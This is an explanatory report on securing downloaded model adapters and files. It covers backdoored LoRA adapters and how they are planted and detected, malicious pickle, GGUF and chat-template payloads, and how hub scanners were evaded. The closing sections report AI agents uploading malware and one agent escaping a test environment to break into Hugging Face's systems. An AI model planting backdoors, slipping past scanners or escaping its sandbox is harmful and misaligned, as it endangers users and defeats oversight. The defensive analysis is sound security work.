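| Repeating a sample of the run | Only in the intervals checked | About 14% in one estimate | The checkers | Most of the checkers, and the limits they use |
| Secret markers | No | About 1% more training, plus a few questions | Nobody | That the provider can't find the markers |
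| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Hours to months of proving | Nobody | The cryptography and the proving software |
| Limit on the change | No | The customer's check stays small even for large models | Nobody | That a change within the limit is harmless |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if all the training runs inside it | 3–6% for part of the process | Nobody, if the isolation holds | The chip's maker and the program inside |

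The shop's job is small enough that the simplest option may be for the shop to rent the hardware and run the training program itself. It would still depend on the cloud company's machines, but its own engineers would choose the data and record the hashes. If it has to use a fine-tuning service, markers take so little effort that it can include them every time.

None of this helps much with the Spanish adapter. Its maker trained it before the shop knew of it and published no log or proof, so the shop can examine only the finished weights.

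## What can a shared adapter hide, and can it be detected?

A shared adapter can do its advertised job well and still carry a backdoor. Existing tests catch many backdoors of the kinds their designers tried, but one attack evaded a published weight scanner every time, and researchers have rarely tested attackers who adapt to the test. So far, tests that run an adapter have carried over between models better than tests that only read its weights.

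### Why adapters suit an attacker

People rarely install a whole language model from a publisher they don't know. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that users are more willing to try a stranger's adapter, because it gives them a customised model for almost no investment. Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Individual developers make most of them, and no institution vets their work.

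An attacker also needs little equipment. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, did all their training on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They made backdoored versions of six adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face. They didn't have the original training data, so they used a language model to write suitable requests and generated the answers with the adapter. They then blended each backdoored version with the original to make the backdoor less conspicuous.

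These are the results for four of the adapters:

| Adapter's job | Task score, original → backdoored | Attack success with the trigger | Same behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | 0.93 → 0.95 | 82% | 7% |
| General chat | 0.83 → 0.82 | 78% | 35% |
| Masking personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 77% | 18% |
| Answering medical questions | 0.65 → 0.64 | 67% | 34% |

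With the trigger present, the safety judge passed malicious content as safe and the medical adapter recommended a particular brand of medicine. The task scores barely changed, so a customer who tried these adapters on their advertised tasks would have seen little sign of a problem. *JailbreakLoRA*, another attack study, treats preserving task performance as the main requirement for an attacker, since people download adapters for the task.

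The last column is more encouraging for defenders. Three of the four backdoors often fired without the trigger, so a tester who looked directly for the bad behaviour would have had a good chance of seeing it. The exception was the safety judge, because the original adapter already made the same mistake 5% of the time.

Merging makes the attack even easier. Liu and colleagues trained one backdoored adapter and merged it with several useful ones, without further training, and the merged adapters kept both the backdoor and their useful skills. An attacker could therefore make infected versions of many popular adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack on two small models. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters refused 98% to 99% of harmful requests before the merge and only 9% to 10% after it. The attack's apparent success on a 3-billion-parameter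 Llama model is weak evidence about the merge, because that model refused at most 2% of harmful requests to begin with.

Image models have the same problem. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for text-to-image models that produced the attacker's chosen image when a prompt contained a certain word and otherwise behaved normally. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

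### One backdoor in detail

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* studied one kind of backdoor in an adapter that labelled messages sent to an AI system as harmless or as prompt injections. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. The researcher started with 546 correctly labelled messages and added copies of some injections, each with a trigger phrase in front and the label "harmless". The phrase cited a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Anyone who knew the phrase could then get an injection past the adapter.

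The table shows how often the trigger worked in adapters for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Some figures are averages of three or more training runs, and others come from a single run.

| Poisoned examples added | Success, 1.5 billion parameters | Success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The attack became reliable at 23 poisoned examples on the smaller model (4.2% of the number of clean examples) and at 15 on the larger one (2.7%). The amount of clean data was fixed, so these results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their ratio to clean ones. Accuracy on ordinary messages stayed between about 94% and 98%, whether or not the adapter had a working backdoor.

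With too few poisoned examples for the attack to work reliably, its success depended heavily on chance. With 22 poisoned examples on the smaller model, the average success rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs. With five on the larger model, success rates in three runs ranged from 3% to 58%. The study attributes the variation to which injections were copied. That may be right, but the same random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three.

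The adapter's rank also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 16 and 32 always responded to the trigger, while adapters of rank 8 did so 53% of the time and were just as accurate on ordinary messages. A developer could choose a low rank to make poisoning harder, although nobody tried more poisoned examples at rank 8. The shop can't choose the rank of the Spanish adapter, because its maker has already set it.

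The backdoor also responded to phrases that were not in the training data. The researcher tried 42 different openings on the smaller Qwen model. After the model was trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, and RFC numbers without a section triggered it 90% of the time. Citations of other technical standards, written in the same style, triggered it only 17% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to "RFC" and a number rather than to technical citations in general.

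A small Llama model trained on the same examples learned instead to react to the trigger's first word, "per", and to almost any message that began that way. In two of the three poisoned adapters, even a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory" set off the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time, because the tokenizer splits that word into pieces and the first is the same "per". The third adapter had only a weak backdoor. A second trigger, a longer phrase in everyday English that claimed an administrator's authority, worked 79% of the time on the smaller Qwen model. It still worked with one word changed, but no unrelated phrase set off the backdoor.

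These differences make testing harder, because even someone who knows the training data can't predict which part of the trigger a model will respond to. A person who downloads the adapter doesn't know the trigger at all.

To find where the backdoor operated, the researcher ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered messages and replaced some of its internal results with those of a clean adapter. If the attack then failed, it must have depended on the replaced results. Each replacement covered one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers out of 28. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each word piece on its own) in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. For attention, the part that draws information from other words, the test replaced the results of only one matrix type, and the success rate stayed at 47% or higher whichever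 layers were chosen. The test compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one.

### Reading the weights

Hub operators would like to check adapters without running them, because running each one takes time and the trigger for any backdoor is unknown. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the adapter's file. It examines the query, key, value and output attention matrices in one layer. For each matrix, it computes the update ΔW = BA and its singular values, σ₁ (the largest) to σᵣ, which are the strengths of the update's separate directions. It then calculates five statistics from the singular values and the entries of ΔW.

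Suppose a rank-4 update has most of its strength in one direction, with singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, while another has four equal values of 2.5. Both sets add up to 10, but the statistics differ:

| Statistic | Formula | Concentrated update | Even update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 8 | 2.5 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | 8.1 | 5 |
| Share of the strongest direction | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | 0.8 | 0.25 |
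| Entropy | −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ), where pⱼ is direction j's share | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| Kurtosis | average of (x − x̄)⁴ / (average of (x − x̄)²)², over the entries x of ΔW | depends on the entries | depends on the entries |

Kurtosis is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. It is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve, and 100 if 99% of the entries are zero and the rest are split equally between +1 and −1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to show up as a concentrated update, because a backdoor teaches the model one simple link between a trigger and a response.

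Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers, f₁ to f₂₀. The detector rescales them and combines them by logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁f₁ + … + w₂₀f₂₀ + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on adapters already known to be clean or poisoned. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5 and a z of 2 gives 0.88. The detector flags any adapter that scores above a threshold, about 0.4 in these experiments.

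The team built a separate detector for each of three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to train each detector and set its threshold, then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly, but the test was easy. Although the adapters were new, the attacks used the same two kinds of trigger as the earlier set, a rare string of letters and the words "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates, from 1% to 5%. The team didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector, and they suggest that such an attacker might spread the malicious change over more directions or matrices. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters per model, each model's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about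 6%.

The adapters were also unusually simple. By default they changed only the four attention matrices of one layer, whereas many real adapters change most layers and the feed-forward blocks as well. The backdoor in the RFC experiments worked mainly through the feed-forward blocks, which this detector doesn't read.

Those experiments also point to a different warning sign: how much the size of the update varies from matrix to matrix. On the smaller Qwen model, this variation separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, while measures of how concentrated the update was had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned adapter higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with size among the weakest of their five statistics.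 The two studies' adapters differed in their tasks, triggers and layers, and any of these might explain the disagreement. Neither pattern looks like a general sign of a backdoor.

The size measure also worked poorly across models and adapter ranks. Its AUC was 1 on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, but 0.645 on the 7-billion-parameter version, where the random starting weights changed the measure more than the poison did. It failed again on the small Llama model, although the average size of the update separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Even on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but needs clean adapters of that rank for comparison.

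A detector's accuracy can drop sharply when the attack changes. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a classifier, trained on adapter weights, that scored 98% to 100% in its designers' own tests. When Chen and colleagues ran it on their blended adapters, it classified every one as clean. Two of those adapters used an inserted sentence as the trigger, a kind PEFTGuard had detected almost perfectly before, so the trigger probably doesn't explain the failure. Chen and colleagues think the blending hid the backdoor's trace in the weights.

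A capable language model does no better at finding backdoors in adapters. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave such a model a one-page list of the words most affected by another model's weight changes and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made a code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. When the whole model had been fine-tuned, the reviewing model found 40 of 47 backdoors and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It found none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

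### Running the adapter

Bulut also tried a comparison of outputs that took little compute. A script ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary coding tasks, which did not need to contain the trigger, and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. Given this list instead, the same language model flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. The backdoor had apparently shifted the word probabilities on ordinary requests, though not enough to change the answer.

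Bulut tested only one narrow kind of backdoor in a very small model, with 270 million parameters, and didn't test an attacker who tried to remove the trace. But the method suits a buyer like the shop, which has the base model and can run both versions on its own customers' questions.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a more direct method, which is to try many possible triggers and see whether any has an odd effect. The researcher put each of 21 phrases in front of messages that the adapter ought to label as injections, and recorded how often it called them harmless. The main score is

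gap = (highest rate for any phrase) − (average rate over all phrases)

In one poisoned adapter, the worst phrase had a rate of 53% and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. A clean adapter had a gap of about 2 points because no phrase made much difference. A backdoor that responds to many phrases can have a smaller gap, so the researcher also used the average rate by itself.

Flagging adapters with a gap above 2.5 points caught all 30 poisoned adapters for the smaller Qwen model and none of the four clean ones. The result was the same without the exact trigger on the list, as long as the list included another RFC. With no RFC on the list and a slightly higher threshold, the test still caught 25 of the 30, and the five it missed all had backdoors that worked only some of the time.

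Unlike the weight test, this test worked on other models without recalibration. The same threshold correctly classified all seven adapters tried on the larger Qwen model and all four on the Llama model. This is because the test measures wrong answers, which mean the same thing on every model, while the normal size of a weight change depends on the model and the adapter's settings.

The evidence is still limited. Only two of those eleven adapters were clean, and the original threshold was based on four more. In the later experiment with the everyday-English trigger, a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points on a longer list of phrases, so the threshold would have flagged it. When that list no longer included anything like the trigger, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, against 2.9 for the clean one, so the gap did not distinguish poisoned adapters from the clean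 one. An attacker can therefore evade this test by choosing an unusual phrase.

Some methods run the adapter but examine the model's internals instead of its answers. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, LLMScan, on their blended adapters. It detected 72% and 89% of the poisoned adapters whose trigger was a fixed sentence, but only 22% and 25% of those triggered by a topic, such as a particular politician. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) examines the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing a request. On Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a clean one did. The comparison can be made without the trigger, but one clean adapter is weak evidence of what is normal, and an adapter without a backdoor might also change when a model refuses.

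The shop could test the Spanish adapter by running its requests for undeserved refunds with and without the adapter, in Spanish and other languages. It could start the requests with various phrases, including order codes, product names and claims to be staff. If undeserved refunds become more common with the adapter, the shop can reject it without learning the trigger.

### Screening a whole hub

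Rare backdoors make even an accurate test hard to use on a large scale. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are poisoned. A test that detects 99% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag

100 × 99% = 99 poisoned adapters
99,900 × 1% = 999 clean adapters

Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, or 9%, would be correct. The false-alarm rate has most of the influence here:

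| Poisoned adapters detected | Clean adapters flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6% | 99 | 5,994 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The first row uses roughly the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the test that raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, and none of these studies had nearly that many.

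A hub could run a second test on each flagged adapter. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 98 poisoned adapters and 10 clean ones would still be flagged. Two tests that read the same weights are unlikely to be independent, so it makes more sense to scan the weights first and then run the adapters that the scan flags. This doesn't help with poisoned adapters that the scan misses.

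A false alarm is a much smaller problem for the shop than for the hub, because the shop can look for another Spanish adapter, while the hub would have to investigate or accuse 999 honest publishers. An untested adapter picked at random from this hub has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned. If it passes a test that detects 99% of attacks, the chance falls to about 1 in 99,000. If the test detects only half of them, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. If the test can't detect the attack at all, as with PEFTGuard and the blended adapters, a pass leaves the chance almost unchanged.

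### The combination that customers use

Testing an adapter means testing it together with a particular base model, at a particular precision, with whatever other adapters the developer has loaded. Changing any of these can change the result.

Some mismatches are honest mistakes. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) recommends two checks before anyone combines adapters. Each adapter must name the exact base model in use, and its update must not be close to zero. Two of four adapters considered for version 0.3 of a Mistral model had been made for versions 0.1 or 0.2. Their updates were of normal size, so only the version check caught them. Another candidate, for a Llama model, had an update at least 50 times smaller than the others and was evidently defective. Both checks take little effort, but the first relies on what the publisher has declared.

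Attackers can deliberately build adapters that look safe individually but remove a model's safeguards when merged, as the paper *Colluding LoRA* described in March 2026. Promptfoo's entry of the same name in a database of AI vulnerabilities lists versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 among the affected models.

As a simplified example, a model might refuse a request when some internal score is above 5, and a harmful request might score 8. Two adapters each lower the score by 2. With either adapter alone, the request scores 6 and the model still refuses, but with both it scores 4 and the model complies. Neither file contains a complete backdoor for a scanner to find.

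A hub can't check every combination of adapters in advance. Ten adapters make 45 pairs, and 100,000 make about 5 billion, not counting larger groups. The shop knows which adapters it will combine. If it loads the Spanish adapter on top of the one it trained on its own dialogues, it has to test the two together, even if each has passed alone.

The precision of the base model's weights can matter just as much. To save memory, companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. In the simplest method, a program divides each weight by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies it by the step size again. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. This rounding usually has little effect on the base model's behaviour, but it slightly changes the weights to which the adapter is added. Customers then use Q(W₀) + BA, where Q(W₀) is the quantised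 base, while a tester who loaded the original weights has examined W₀ + BA.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, showed that an attacker can make an adapter respond to this difference. Their adapters made correct decisions with the original base model but wrong ones on chosen kinds of request once the base was quantised. The attacker didn't alter the base model or know which quantisation settings the victim would use. One adapter, used for content moderation, passed prohibited requests as safe. Another, used to choose which software function to call, picked the wrong function but formatted the call correctly, so the next program would carry it out. A similar adapter at the shop might issue a refund when the customer had only asked where a parcel was.

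The weights of these adapters looked much like those of harmless ones, so inspecting them would probably not have revealed the attack. But the attack affects a whole class of ordinary requests and needs no secret phrase to trigger it, so a tester who runs that kind of request on the quantised model will see it.

Li and colleagues propose running the same requests before and after quantisation and comparing both sets of decisions with the correct ones. Suppose the shop tries 1,000 requests that don't deserve a refund, with these results:

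| | Original base | Quantised base |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Spanish adapter | 3 refunds | 4 refunds |
| With the Spanish adapter | 3 refunds | 41 refunds |

The 41 refunds are reason enough for the shop not to use this combination. Quantisation alone added one refund and the adapter alone added none, so the problem comes from using them together. The cause might be an attack or an accidental incompatibility, and the shop should reject the adapter in either case.

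The shop has to repeat the test whenever it changes the base model, the quantisation settings or the set of adapters. If the assistant loads the Spanish adapter only for Spanish-speaking customers, the shop has two configurations to test each time. All of these checks also require opening the adapter's file, and with some file formats, opening the file can run an attacker's code.

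## What can run when a downloaded model or dataset is opened, and do hubs catch it?

Opening a downloaded model or preparing a downloaded dataset can run a stranger's program on the user's computer. Hubs scan for such programs and usually remove them soon after someone reports them, but their scanners missed several attacks in 2026. These programs can do more damage than a backdoored adapter. A backdoor in the Spanish adapter might cost the shop some refunds, while a program hidden among the adapter's files could steal the shop's passwords before the assistant answers any customers.

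### Programs inside model files

Many model files, especially older ones, use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them in order. To rebuild a date, the instructions amount to this:

1. Find the function that makes dates.
2. Take the numbers 2026, 5 and 7.
3. Call the function with those numbers.

Opening a pickle file can call almost any function named in it, including one that runs commands on the computer. JFrog (2025), a software security vendor, lists PyTorch, Joblib, NumPy and Dill among the tools whose files carry this risk.

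PyTorch, the library behind most open language models, now blocks most such attacks by default. Since version 2.6, its loading function has used a setting called weights_only, which accepts only a short list of functions and data types needed to rebuild weights. This default blocks the malicious pickle files from a November 2026 attack, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's research. Developers lose this protection if they switch the setting off, perhaps because an old file won't load. It also doesn't cover other programs that open pickle files.

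Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions. The file starts with a list of the weight matrices and their positions, and the rest is numbers. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file with any bytes left over. An attacker therefore can't attach a program to the end. If the Spanish adapter is available in both formats, the shop should take the safetensors version.

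Safetensors makes only the weights file safe to open. The weights can still contain a backdoor, and the repository usually holds other files that the loading program also reads. The conversion to safetensors has also been a weak point. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate the bot that converts models on Hugging Face. An attacker could have posed as the bot to propose changes to other people's models.

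Formats other than pickle can also carry code. Some TensorFlow models contain "Lambda layers", pieces of Python that can run when someone loads the model or uses it to make a prediction. JFrog warns that an attacker can build extra calculations into an ONNX model that change its results, although many people consider the ONNX format safer.

### Custom code, chat templates and dataset loaders

Most developers load open models with Hugging Face's transformers library, which includes the code for common designs. For an unusual design, a publisher can add Python files to the repository and point to them in the configuration file. The library runs these files only if the developer sets trust_remote_code to true. They can then do anything the developer's own programs can do, and they run before the library reads any weights. A developer who reads the files first also has to pin the exact commit,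 because the publisher can change them later.

Chat models also need a chat template, a small program that combines the instructions and messages into the text the model reads. It runs on every prompt, and people almost never look at it, as Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read*. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, the template is part of the model file. Safetensors repositories keep the template in a separate file, so choosing safetensors doesn't remove it.

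A malicious template might try to run commands on the computer. The transformers library and the usual GGUF programs prevent this by running templates in a restricted environment, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers have no such restriction.

A template can also add text to the conversation, and the restricted environment doesn't prevent this because templates are meant to add text. At the shop, a template could add "the manager has approved this refund" whenever a message contained a certain phrase, and the sentence would never appear in the chat window. The security company Pillar Security demonstrated such hidden instructions in July 2025, and Düzgün cites a later study that tested them on 18 models.

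A template is much easier for the shop to check than weights, because it is readable text. An engineer can compare the downloaded template with the one from the base model's maker and read the differences. The shop can also set its server to use an approved template and ignore any that come with a download.

Loading a dataset can also run code. Some datasets come with a loading script, a Python program that fetches and arranges the examples on the computer of whoever loads them. A dataset without a script may still have a configuration file, and a badly designed program can run part of that file as code. The shop's 50,000 dialogues don't need a script or a configuration file, since a text file with one dialogue per line is enough for training.

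### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face scans files with the antivirus program ClamAV whenever someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco supplies an updated version of the scanning engine. Picklescan, which Hugging Face developed with Microsoft, looks for dangerous functions in pickle files. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also run their own scans. VirusTotal, which compares files with a large malware database, covers more than 2.2 million public repositories, according to Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

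Hugging Face's antivirus scan may not cover large files. According to the site's documentation in July 2026, the scan covered every file, but in November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reported that the documentation limited the scan to files under 2 gigabytes. Such a limit would exclude many popular models, since a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

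If a scanner finds an unsafe file, the repository's page shows a warning. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, Hugging Face leaves most flagged models online and lets users decide whether to use them, which works only if users see the page. The shop's servers would probably download the adapter automatically, and in an early study Protect AI found that such downloads produced no warning.

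A "verified" badge on an organisation's page helps users tell a company's real account from an imitation, but it doesn't show that the files are safe. Hugging Face also lets publishers sign their changes and upload through an automated build system. Each repository keeps a history of its commits, so the shop can see when a file changed and pin an earlier version.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

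In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged, and called the technique nullifAI. Each model's pickle file began with code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and the file was broken at a point soon after that code.

Picklescan had a blocklist of dangerous functions, but it checked that a file was valid before it searched for them. Python makes no such check and follows the file's instructions until one fails. If instruction 3 calls the attacker's code and instruction 9 is broken, Python runs the attacker's code before it stops at instruction 9. Picklescan stopped with an error at the broken instruction without reporting the dangerous function.

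ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files, one valid and one invalid, that differed by one byte. Both files ran their code when opened, but Picklescan detected the dangerous function only in the valid one.

The two malicious models were probably an experiment, since their unusual compression kept PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

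That repair closed one gap, but a blocklist can contain only functions already known to be dangerous. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found other functions that could run code and were not on Picklescan's list. JFrog found a model that the hub had marked as safe, although opening it would use a function from the transformers library to download and load a second, malicious model. PyTorch's weights_only setting instead refuses any function that is not on its approved list, so an attacker gains nothing by finding an unlisted dangerous function.

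Running several scanners doesn't guarantee detection either. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that a fake Qwen2 language model stayed on the hub for three days in March 2026 and had 108 downloads. Each of the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet run. Checking the file size would have shown that it was not a language model, because the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. That is enough for about 5,000 weights at two bytes each, while even the smallest Qwen2 model has hundreds of millions.

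### Three cases from 2026

In May 2026, the top trending repository on Hugging Face was a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without changing the repository. A scanner that looked only at the repository's files could not have detected those commands.

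The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. Its download rate was more than three times that of a model with 3 million downloads a month. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names looked automatically generated. The number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it, but another account had uploaded six repositories with a very similar script two weeks earlier.

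On 24 November, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent was running on GPT-5.4 and that nobody has identified the person directing it. The attack could start through custom Python, two pickle files or the chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys, which is how JFrog traced it.

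Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and relied on custom Python. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

The stolen data was meant to go to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows all traffic to the hub would have let it out. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had already described another attacker who stored stolen data there in April. If the shop's servers only need to download models, the shop can block them from uploading anything.

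On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads. The title of his article describes these downloads as "2400+ victims", but he acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file had a Windows remote-access program appended after the weights. The models worked normally because programs that load GGUF files never read that part. A modified chat template instructed the model to start every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran it would start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert.

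A GGUF file's length can reveal an attached program. The file's list of weights gives the position of the last one, so a checker can calculate where the file should end. If the file should be 5,000 megabytes long but is 5,012, the extra 12 megabytes should be investigated.

Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with normal templates and added the malicious ones on 26 November. A company that reviewed the template on 25 November and pinned that version would have avoided the malicious template. It would still have had the hidden program on its computers, though users would have seen no instruction to start it.

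The other account, timdedid, published three models whose attack required no human mistake. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction telling the model to download and run a script. This could work only if the model was part of an agent with permission to run commands.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days, but KIberblick found that on 29 November a copy of one malicious file, with an identical hash, was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models. Hugging Face also can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

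Safetensors would have fully prevented only the March attack:

| Attack | What started the harmful code | Would safetensors have prevented it? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2, March | Opening a pickle file | Yes | 108 |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | The user running a script | No | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated |
| Fake Llama, November | Custom Python, a pickle file or the template | Only the pickle route | No known victims |
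| Mir2k, November | The user running a command from the model's answer | Only the attached program, not the template | 1,946 |
| timdedid, November | An agent obeying the template | No | 482 |

### Flagged models and malicious models

Düzgün's five malicious models, one for every 655,000 repositories, are far fewer than an earlier scan flagged. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about one model for every 27 repositories.

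Much of the difference comes from what each counted. Protect AI flags any model that can run code when someone loads or uses it, whatever the publisher intended. It argues that a scanner shouldn't try to guess intent, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. Düzgün counted only models in which he had found an actual attack.

Legitimate models often contain code too. JFrog examined every model that the hub's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of the warnings were false alarms. A common cause was getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. More than 28,000 other models carried the weaker label "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog worries that users have learned to ignore that label.

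Both companies sell scanners, and each company's figure supports its own product. The two figures are compatible because a model that can run code isn't necessarily malicious. Even among the roughly 100 code-running models that JFrog reported in 2024, most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, according to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024).

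These counts answer different questions:

| Count | Models searched | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,354 (Protect AI, early study) | More than 400,000 | Models with functions that can run any code |
| 51,700 (Protect AI, April 2025) | 1.41 million repositories | Models with at least one unsafe or suspicious issue |
| 5 (Düzgün, November 2026) | 3.27 million repositories | GGUF models with a confirmed attack |

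In its early study, Protect AI also found that the hub's own scans had not marked 1,347 of the 3,354 models (40%) as unsafe. This doesn't mean that the hub missed 1,347 attacks.

Düzgün's count of five malicious models is also incomplete. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the five amount to about one in 45,000 of those. Düzgün ran the scan two days after Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories. A scan on a single day misses whatever the hub has already removed, and attackers can keep uploading more. People also don't choose models at random, so a fake at the top of the trending list can reach far more of them than thousands of obscure repositories.

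As with tests of adapters, false alarms matter less to the shop than to the hub. The shop can ask the publisher for a safetensors version if a scanner flags the Spanish adapter because it contains a pickle file. But if Hugging Face deleted every pickle file its scanner flagged, more than 96% of the deletions would be mistakes, according to JFrog's estimate.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its own machines for processing uploaded datasets. The attacker used both a dataset loader that accepted outside code and a flaw in the handling of a configuration file. From that machine, the attacker took passwords and keys for cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend.

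According to Willison (2026), the attacker was an AI agent from OpenAI that had broken out of a test environment through a flaw in a package proxy, which is software that passes on downloads from package registries. Hugging Face closed both routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

People who download models mainly need to know whether the agent changed any of them. Hugging Face reported that it found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users), but its disclosure doesn't explain how it checked the public models. It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had "verified" that its published packages and container images (the ready-made bundles in which it runs programs) were clean.

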